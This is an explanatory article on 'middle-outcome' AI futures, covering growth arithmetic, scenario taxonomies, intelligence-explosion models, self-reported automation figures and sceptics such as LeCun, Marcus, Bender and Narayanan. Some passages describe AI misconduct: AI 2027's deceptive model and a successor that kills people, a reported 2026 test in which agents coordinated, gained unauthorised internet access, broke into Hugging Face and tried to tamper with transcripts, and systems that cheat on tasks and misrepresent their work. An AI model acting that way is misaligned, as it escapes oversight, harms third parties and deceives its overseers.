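# Middle-outcome scenarios for advanced AI

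## What counts as a middle outcome

Middle-outcome scenarios describe futures in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) changes the economy and society a great deal, but unevenly and over years or decades. In one imagined version of the early 2040s, AI systems write nearly all commercial software and most first drafts of contracts, and an accounting firm of five does work that took thirty people in 2025. Hospitals use AI to read scans, but the law still requires a licensed doctor to sign each report. Building sites employ about as many people as they used to. A rich country's economy grows at 3% a year instead of 2%, and a few professions have shrunk badly. Several competing companies sell the AI systems, and none of them can dictate terms to a government.

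A middle outcome falls between two extremes. At the limited-tool end, AI has lasting value for only a modest set of tasks. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* illustrates this with its "Plateau" scenario, in which developers run short of training data, models keep failing at basic reasoning, and the technology ends up in useful but narrow products. At the sudden-takeover end, capability jumps so fast that one system or organisation can gain decisive control, a possibility that the scenario *AI 2027* brought to a wide public.

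A middle outcome has large effects, unlike outcomes in which AI remains a limited tool. It differs from a takeover in its pace and in that nobody seizes control. It isn't necessarily pleasant, and can include ruined trades and heavy surveillance as well as cheap medicine.

### Capability, spread, evenness and control

People may call a forecast "middle" based on how capable AI becomes, how fast it spreads, how evenly its effects fall, or who controls it. A forecast can be in the middle on one of these questions and extreme on another.

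AI systems can already be good enough for a job long before they are widely used for it. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI coding assistants reached widespread use among software developers within one to four years of release. Diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training.

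Evenness applies to places as well as occupations. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but Bengio and colleagues estimate that the share is probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Averages can also hide severe losses in one occupation. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the example of hand-weavers in the early nineteenth century, whose wages and employment fell sharply once the mechanised loom spread, even as the industrial revolution made the country as a whole richer. Who controls a technology is a separate question, because even one that takes forty years to spread could end up belonging to two companies.

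Definitions of a middle outcome can vary widely. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025), a work of scenario fiction, uses "medium" for any future in which AI has large effects but stays short of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In the story, gains in raw intelligence become harder and more expensive. By spring 2027, roughly 4% of people are still qualitatively smarter than the best models, and AI research is hard to automate. But most office work does not require someone from that 4%, so companies put AI agents into the vast majority of ordinary knowledge work within months. By summer 2027, hiring for such work has nearly stopped, though regulators and unions protect lawyers and teachers for a while.

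This forecast is in the middle on capability but close to the most extreme position anyone holds on spread, and it fits poorly with a definition that requires years or decades. The three writers also think it "nearly certain" that at least a medium future will arrive within five to ten years. "At least" includes futures with superintelligence, so the claim does not show how likely they think the middle outcome itself is.

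### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most cognitive work at least as well as people, though forecasters define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The choice of definition greatly affects the forecast date. The report cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor".

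The term "transformative AI" describes AI by its effects on the world, regardless of how the system works internally. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later modellers often quantified this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Others set a lower threshold, such as a doubling of the rate of technological progress. A system could therefore count as AGI for years before it transformed anything, and many narrower systems might together be transformative even if none of them counted as AGI.

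A general-purpose technology is one that most sectors use, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions. Steam, electricity and computing are the standard examples. Diffusion is the spread of such a technology from its first use to ordinary use across firms, people and countries. The diffusion of electric motors included both their installation in most factories and the slower work of rebuilding the factories around them.

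Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists commonly write output as Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour, α is capital's share of income and A is TFP. Output growth then equals TFP growth, plus α times capital growth, plus (1−α) times labour growth. For example, if α is one third, capital grows by 3% a year and labour grows by 0.6%, capital and labour together add 1.4 percentage points to growth, so an economy growing at 2.4% has TFP growth of 1%.

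The distinction matters for AI because a boom in data centres raises output through K, even if AI has not yet made any office more productive. An AI system raises A when it lets the same staff produce more with the same equipment.

### What the growth rates amount to

Forecasts of AI's economic effect often differ by what looks like a point or two. An economy that produces 100 today and grows at a constant rate g produces 100 × (1 + g)^25 after 25 years:

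| Growth per year | Output after 25 years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 164 | 35 years |
| 2.5% | 185 | 28 years |
| 3.5% | 236 | 20 years |
| 30% | about 70,600 | 2.6 years |

If annual growth rises from 2% to 2.5%, the change is hard to notice in any single year, but after 25 years the economy is 13% larger than it would have been at 2%. At 3.5% growth, it is 44% larger, which is the difference between an ordinary generation and a very good one. At 30%, a common threshold for "explosive" growth and ten times a 3% growth rate, it is about 430 times as large.

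How long the extra growth lasts matters as much as how large it is. An economy that grows at 3% for ten years and then falls back to 2% ends up only about 10% larger than one that grows at 2% throughout. So two economists can agree on how much AI will boost growth next year and still disagree widely about the size of the economy in 2050.

No agreed line divides middle from explosive growth, and the terms can mislead. Sarma and colleagues report that the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, and at that rate an economy would be roughly 76 times as large after 25 years. Most economists would call the resulting world unrecognisable, even though the takeoff counts as slow under this definition.

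### How published scenarios divide the range

*Five Worlds of AI*, written in 2023 by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, sorts futures mainly by what becomes of human society. In "AI-Fizzle", progress stalls and the technology disappoints, much as nuclear power did. In "Futurama", AI changes society about as much as the industrial or information revolution did, but no more. People go on using it as a tool, and the benefits outweigh the harm. "AI-Dystopia" starts from similar technical assumptions, but surveillance grows, jobs vanish, a tiny elite gets rich, and rulers no longer depend on human subordinates who might refuse an order. In the remaining two worlds, AI improves itself without human help and becomes something like a new species, which is benevolent in "Singularia" and lethal in "Paperclipalypse".

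Futurama and AI-Dystopia are both middle outcomes, but they differ in how evenly AI's benefits are shared and who controls it. Aaronson and Barak say that they chose extreme cases, that mixtures are possible, and that people might disagree about whether a given future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia. They add that these two worlds deserve attention because ordinary regulation could decide which one people get. Regulation would hardly matter if AI fizzles, would be superfluous if benevolent machines are on the way, and would at best delay lethal machines by a few years.

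Forecasters answering Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) gave Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%. The combined 56% for the two middle worlds, Futurama and AI-Dystopia, deserves more attention than the split between them, which depends heavily on who is judging. Neither figure deserves much, though, because there were only 245 forecasters and the question stays open until the end of 2049, so they have not yet been able to learn from their errors.

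*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sorts scenarios by AI capability instead, and only to 2030. In its four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each has a historical parallel: the speed of passenger aircraft levelled off after 1960, discoveries of antibiotics slowed after a golden era, computer chips kept doubling in power for five decades, and DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially. The team judged all four scenarios plausible and did not assign probabilities.

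To illustrate the trajectories, they extrapolated the length of software task that an AI system completes more than half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The projected length for mid-2030 is 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows and 24 days if it continues. The stalled figure assumes a plateau at twice the 2025 level, and the slowed figure assumes that each doubling takes 30% longer than it does now.

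These numbers quickly became outdated. According to Sarma and colleagues, the evaluation group METR estimated nearly five hours for one model in December 2025, two months before the OECD paper came out. Progress may still stall, but if it does, it will plateau at a higher level than in the scenario.

None of the four trajectories is a middle outcome by itself, because none specifies how people use the systems. Hobbs and colleagues expect adoption of existing abilities to continue even in the stalled case, and firms could spend the 2030s reorganising around them. They also say that rapid technical progress might coincide with slower adoption and declining public acceptance. Their closest scenario to the limited-tool end is a variant of the stalled case called "AI as a narrow tool", in which systems get better at coding and mathematics, but the skill does not carry over to other work and they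 cannot chain tasks towards a larger goal. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* separates capability from other questions more fully. It groups five scenarios under three capability trajectories and treats adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation as separate uncertainties.

Tawil instead divides the debate by predictions about jobs. The alarmed expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade, the patient expect displacement over several decades or longer, and the excited expect AI to create more work than it destroys. The patient camp includes people who disagree about how large the eventual change will be. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose large effects will take decades, while Emily Bender and Alex Hanna doubt that it will make most people's work easier at all. The two pairs might well agree about unemployment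 in 2032, so a classification based on job losses over the next ten or fifteen years cannot distinguish a middle outcome from the limited-tool end.

Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three groups. Scaling maximalists expect larger versions of today's systems, helped by AI-assisted research, to yield AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Paradigm-shift advocates think deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data) is a sound foundation but needs new ideas, and they expect AGI between the 2030s and the 2050s, or later. Economic skeptics may hold any view about when AGI will arrive, but they doubt it would transform the economy quickly, since robots and factories take time to build, organisations take time to change, and voters and workers may resist. They put the transformation in the 2040s or later. The limited-tool end is largely missing from this classification because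 Sarma and colleagues assume that investment and improvement will continue, and they don't explore a long stagnation in detail.

The RAND team disclose that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting, while the human researchers directed the work, checked the citations and revised the text. Their review caught invented references and places where the drafts had conflated distinct concepts. At least one confusion seems to remain. The summary defines high-level machine intelligence as machines outperforming humans at every task, but a later chapter, discussing the same survey, defines it as machines carrying out most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower standard. The report is more reliable as an overview of positions than as a source for any single figure.

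Sarma and colleagues' most useful contribution here is to treat slow diffusion as "a distinct dimension of disagreement", separate from late AGI. They distinguish when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it has a measurable effect on productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. AI researchers tend to forecast when the capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast its effect. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major impact on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. AGI would then exist for fifteen years with little visible effect on employment figures.

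## The two ends of the range: sudden takeover and limited tool

People at both ends of the range think the slow spread of AI through ordinary firms matters less than it seems. Those who fear a sudden takeover expect the decisive events to happen inside a few AI companies, before most firms have reorganised. Those who expect AI to be a limited tool think it will offer too little value for its spread to matter much.

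### How a takeover would unfold

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether the first project to develop such a machine would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. He reasoned that if AI advances from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, the second project will probably still be near human level when the first has far surpassed it, but if the transition takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

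*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, tells this as a month-by-month story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains its models mainly to do AI research. By March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a model that writes code better than any person, and its algorithms improve four times as fast as with human staff alone. By September a successor does research better than any human, and OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. China has stolen an earlier model by then, so the company and the White House are afraid to stop, even when staff find signs that the new model is deceiving them.

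In one ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain presses on. The model designs a successor that is loyal to it, officials and generals come to depend on the successor, and people gradually hand over power until the successor no longer needs them and kills them. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and builds a model it can trust, which a small committee of officials and executives ends up controlling.

The argument has four steps: AI takes over AI research, progress compounds, one developer or system pulls ahead, and that lead gives it control. Its proponents account for friction. In the story, 200,000 AI coders yield only a fourfold gain because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding.

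*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also addresses the objection that institutions such as hospitals adopt software slowly. It names the AI companies themselves, the government and the military as the adopters that matter most in the group's *AI 2027* scenario. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their newest models in-house. The group expects self-improvement to produce continuous growth that becomes extremely steep, like the face of Mount Everest, rather than to switch on at a single moment.

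### From automated research to compounding progress

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent full statement of the first two steps. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that AI systems able to do research and development (R&D) act as extra researchers who build better systems, which in turn act as even more researchers. They concentrate on software because a company can use an improved model to develop its successor almost immediately, whereas chip factories take years to build.

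The estimate of the possible workforce starts from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. AI agents wrote an average of about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, within a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that models are as good as top human experts, that they cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI devotes all its capacity for running models to research, leaving none for customers.

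Even a workforce of that size might not make progress accelerate, because discoveries usually get harder as the easy ones run out. Chan and colleagues model the contest with an equation from growth economics:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how much harder discovery becomes as software improves. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, because better software means more or better researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1.

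Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. Using the average parameter values behind these estimates (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

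That calculation is fragile. Two of the three 90% intervals around Ho and Whitfill's estimates include values below 1. At r = 0.75, which both of those intervals include, each doubling would take about 19% longer than the last, and the ninth would take a year and a half. The historical data also come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the gains that Ho and Whitfill credit to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the true r lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them could raise r.

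The equation leaves out other obstacles. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on computers. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion, but nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments must grow this way. Training runs can also take three months or more. Extra researchers cannot easily shorten them, though they could keep improving an existing model in the meantime.

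### The evidence from 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by an economist at METR, treats full automation and acceleration as separate events. It calls acceleration "self-sustaining" if progress would keep speeding up without more human researchers or computing power. In its models, machines that can design better machines may not set off the explosion Good assumed would follow, if ideas get harder to find or another input runs short. Acceleration can also start before automation is complete, if partial help from AI is strong enough.

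They and Chan and colleagues collect the available figures on how much AI contributes to its own development:

| Measure | Reported change | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic |
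| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| How often Claude beats human researchers at research decisions | From 50% for 2025 models to 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing spent on running coding models internally | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain among technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers themselves, in a METR survey |

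Every figure in the table is self-reported. Anthropic describes the 26% as the share of the work that Claude "leads", and says in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that it used its own models to make the ratings. The rise in five months is still striking, and if the method stayed the same, an error in the overall level of the ratings would not explain it away.

Doing a large share of the work does not translate directly into faster progress. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with much of the remaining work, so the real gain could be larger. But somebody has to check the results, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic. Engineers call this pattern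 Amdahl's law: when one part of a process gets faster, the slowest remaining part limits the overall speed.

OpenAI's recent claims need the same care. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the Chan paper dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI says its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days. But *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

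Anthropic does not think its models have set off an acceleration. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research staff and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. This is also a self-assessment, and the company has reasons both to overstate and to understate the effect, since high productivity figures help sell the product and crossing a safety threshold would be awkward.

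Estimates differ on how much productivity must rise to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive, and the company said that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects that conversion and guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough to double progress. If that guess is right, a true fourfold uplift would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace, which is a good reason to doubt the fourfold figure.

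Cunningham and colleagues offer the most explicit test. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and ask how much more productive research becomes for each extra point. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

return to research × extra research effort per point × extra points from better algorithms > 1

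They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year. They put the effect of better algorithms at about 6.5. The middle number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so one more point on the index must make research more than about 15% more productive.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. If AI gave researchers no benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, each point multiplied their productivity by an average of 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think recent points probably added more than earlier ones. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for progress to keep speeding up by itself, but seem to be getting stronger.

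Their conclusion is sensitive to inputs that nobody has measured well. One estimate in their literature survey is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If so, and if research inputs still grow threefold, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and a 9% gain would exceed it. However, they also think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high. If the uplift were twofold, the top of METR's survey range, the gain would be about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds.

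The return to research is essentially the r of the earlier equation. With Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1, even complete automation would keep progress at a constant pace, while with Ho and Whitfill's values progress would accelerate rapidly. The forecast for a fully automated laboratory therefore depends heavily on this poorly known ratio.

There is less disagreement about the present than the public debate suggests. Chan and colleagues also accept that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that AI researchers are noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. If a change came, outsiders might learn of it late. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that public evidence depends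 almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies, so it may be difficult to detect an explosion or rule one out in advance.

Fast progress is not good evidence of a self-sustaining loop. In the model presented in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and a system can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates.

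### Acceleration in only some abilities

A feedback loop could speed up AI research without speeding up the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce economic value. The loop needs only the narrow kind. A model can test a change to training code within hours, but it takes longer to learn whether its advice improved a factory or a school. AI might therefore improve quickly at software, mathematics and games but slowly at messier work. Narrow progress might also produce a discovery, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, that quickly made AI better at everything else.

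Even within AI research, a spurt may stop once the part that AI can improve no longer matters. Suppose that half the computation used to train a model goes to one process and half to another. If AI makes one process a thousand times more efficient but cannot help with the other, training still takes just over half as much computation as before. Some components also have limited room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

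### From a lead to control

Compounding progress may not put any single developer ahead. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also models several developers at once. In that model, improvements that spread between organisations can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single developer is, so all of them would advance quickly together. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly released models trail the best closed ones by four months, a gap short enough to make a monopoly look unlikely today.

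The same four-month lead would matter much more in an intelligence explosion. If progress were ten times faster than today, a follower four months behind would be more than three years behind at today's pace. Acceleration could therefore magnify a small lead unless rivals copied the leader's methods faster than they do now. Copying would be harder if companies kept their best models for internal use.

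Whoever gains a lead in AI must then turn it into power over people who would resist. Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to do this. A state might turn a modest advantage in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. And a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or consolidate power.

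They also list obstacles to a sudden takeover. AI may become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general, and even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for experiments and for supply chains of specialised materials. Rivals who feared a decisive lead might threaten or attack the leader before it gained one.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimates how soon two later stages would follow the arrival of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 50% chance that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields arrives within four years. He also gives a 50% chance of reaching the "point of no return" within ten years, and a 25% chance that it takes more than fifty. After that point, people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them.

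Alexander gives a wide range because the point of no return probably requires either superhuman AI that has spread widely or a much stronger superintelligence that has spread to an unknown extent. Ordinary diffusion therefore still matters, although the takeover argument initially excludes it. In the future he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s, when economic growth "goes vertical". Much of the 2030s would then look like a middle outcome to the people living through it.

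In 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident bears on whether AI systems might seize control themselves, because it shows that systems well short of superintelligence can escape their limits and work together. It doesn't show that they could hold on to power once people had noticed and begun to shut them down.

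Political resistance could also break the chain much earlier. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress still depends on more computing power, even town councils with no opinion about superintelligence may slow it down.

### Can language models become generally intelligent?

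Critics who see AI as a limited tool make three separate claims, and evidence against one may not weaken the others. The most technical claim is that language models cannot reach general intelligence, no matter how large they are.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, argues that language models learn from the wrong material because text captures little of the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have read, and has learned from it how objects fall and what people do when pushed. LeCun wants systems that learn an internal model of the world from video and other sensory data, predict the consequences of possible actions, and use those predictions to plan. He proposed a design for one in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*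 (2022).

He also argues mathematically that a language model, which writes one token at a time, is less likely to stay correct the longer its answer is. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1−e)^n. If e is one in ten thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would succeed 90% of the time, and an answer of 100,000 tokens would almost never succeed.

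AI systems' success on long tasks has badly weakened this argument. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. An agent that works for eight hours may write half a million tokens, and for half of such runs to succeed under LeCun's formula, e would have to be about one in 700,000. More plausibly, the systems correct many of their errors by running their code, seeing it fail and trying again, whereas the formula assumes that no mistake can be repaired.

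LeCun's argument about the physical world has held up better, since success at coding and mathematics does not test it. But he objects to only one kind of AI and expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually by another route. If he is right, the result may be a delay instead of a permanent limit, so he does not really belong at the limited-tool end.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has made a related criticism since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He argues that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on others, because they lack the explicit rules and symbols found in algebra or computer programs. He wants hybrid systems that combine neural networks with such rules and symbols. In a 2022 essay he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", which has proved a poor forecast of what the technology would be able to do.

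Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. Chan and colleagues, who are not sceptics, write that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can complete. Marcus can also point out that leading systems now write and run programs as they work, which gives them some of the symbolic machinery he asked for. Their success is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of what a language model could do alone.

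AI could still be more than a limited tool even if LeCun and Marcus are both correct about general intelligence. A system that cannot learn like a child may still draft contracts and repair software, and those uses alone could produce a middle outcome.

### Is AI mostly marketing?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term that lumps together unrelated technologies and makes them sound like minds. In their account, a chatbot produces likely sequences of words, and the reader supplies the meaning. They say companies use the impression of intelligence to attract investment and to justify replacing secure jobs with worse-paid ones. They add that warnings about superintelligence also help the sellers by making the product seem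 more powerful than it is.

Bender had already used a thought experiment to illustrate the point about meaning in a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns, then cuts the line and answers in one person's place. Its small talk is convincing. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

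AI's capabilities in 2026 make it hard to maintain that there is little behind the marketing. Someone who needs working software can run a program written by AI and see whether it works, regardless of what the model understands. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue grows about threefold a year. Citing a single source, Reuters reported that Anthropic's revenue run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). Hype can lead people to buy a first subscription, but it's a poor explanation for growth on that scale.

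Other parts of the criticism still hold despite the companies' revenue. The companies may never make a profit, since investors still pay for much of their spending, and workers may not gain when their employers buy the product. Bender and Hanna's advice to distrust sellers' claims is also sound. For example, the best available estimate of whether AI is speeding up its own development relies on Anthropic's staff to say how productive Anthropic's product makes them.

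### Are there enough tasks worth automating?

A third kind of sceptic accepts that the systems work but doubts that they will pay for themselves. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg and colleagues, 2024) made this case for computer vision. It gave the example of a bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year, less than it would cost to build and maintain. The paper found that, across the American economy, automation would have been worthwhile only for tasks that made up 23% of the wages paid for such visual work. Daron Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on growth draws on this finding.

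Two changes have weakened the argument. The bakery had to pay for a system built for its own needs, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model spreads the development cost over millions of customers. The price of a given level of performance has also fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, according to figures cited by Chan and colleagues.

Even when an AI model is cheap to use, checking and redoing its work can take as long as doing the task without it. Suppose that a task takes an employee an hour. An AI system does it in a minute for a few cents, but the employee needs 40 minutes to check the result and has to redo the work from scratch one time in three. Redoing adds an average of 20 minutes per task, so the firm saves no employee time. That would be true even if the model were free, but halving its failure rate would save ten minutes per task.

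This may partly explain why so many firms see no benefit yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These answers could mean either that AI has few profitable uses or that most firms have barely begun to use it.

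## AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would expect most firms to have barely begun using AI, however capable the systems have become. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. Such technologies eventually reach into almost everything, but this takes decades because people, companies and laws adjust slowly.

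Narayanan and Kapoor describe present-day AI as a tool and argue that picturing it as a humanlike mind is a poor guide to its effects on society. They predict that AI will transform the economy gradually and that people will stay in control of it. They call this the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They don't claim that progress will then stop. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but that trying to predict computers would have been futile. They recommend that governments treat AI as they treat other powerful technologies and avoid drastic measures designed for a machine that nobody could control.

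The word "normal" has confused many readers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They chose "normal" to oppose the idea that AI is an exception to everything known about technology. In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal", even if it takes decades. Narayanan did not dispute the scale, but he disagrees with the AI companies about the pace and about who stays in charge.

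### From invention to changed institutions

The essay distinguishes the invention of AI methods from the development of products, and both of these from diffusion. In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and illustrates the resulting four stages with AI coding:

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
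|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around a few popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliability in real use, and working knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps | Old habits, and the time it takes to learn what a tool does well |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Company structures, professional norms and laws |

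Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI research is less inventive than its volume suggests. They point to an analysis of over a billion citations, which found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers. But they say their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the other three stages would still take time.

AI products take a long time to develop because errors in the real world have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. This took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Much of the knowledge within a company is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat such loops in every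 sector, and for complex tasks in every organisation.

Even a finished product changes little until people reorganise around it. Factories needed about forty years to get large productivity gains from electric power. The guide also cites air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm in not modernising it. Individual habits change slowly but predictably, whereas reforms that need many parties to agree may take far longer or never happen.

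The essay's main example of a method that failed in use is a tool from Epic, an American company that sells health-record software. The tool was meant to predict which patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. That input was an excellent clue in historical records, but it isn't available yet when a prediction would help.

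Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that complex models contain mistakes that are hard to catch before real use, so caution is reasonable where lives or livelihoods depend on the result. They and their colleagues compiled a list of about 50 kinds of system that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most used simple, decades-old statistical methods.

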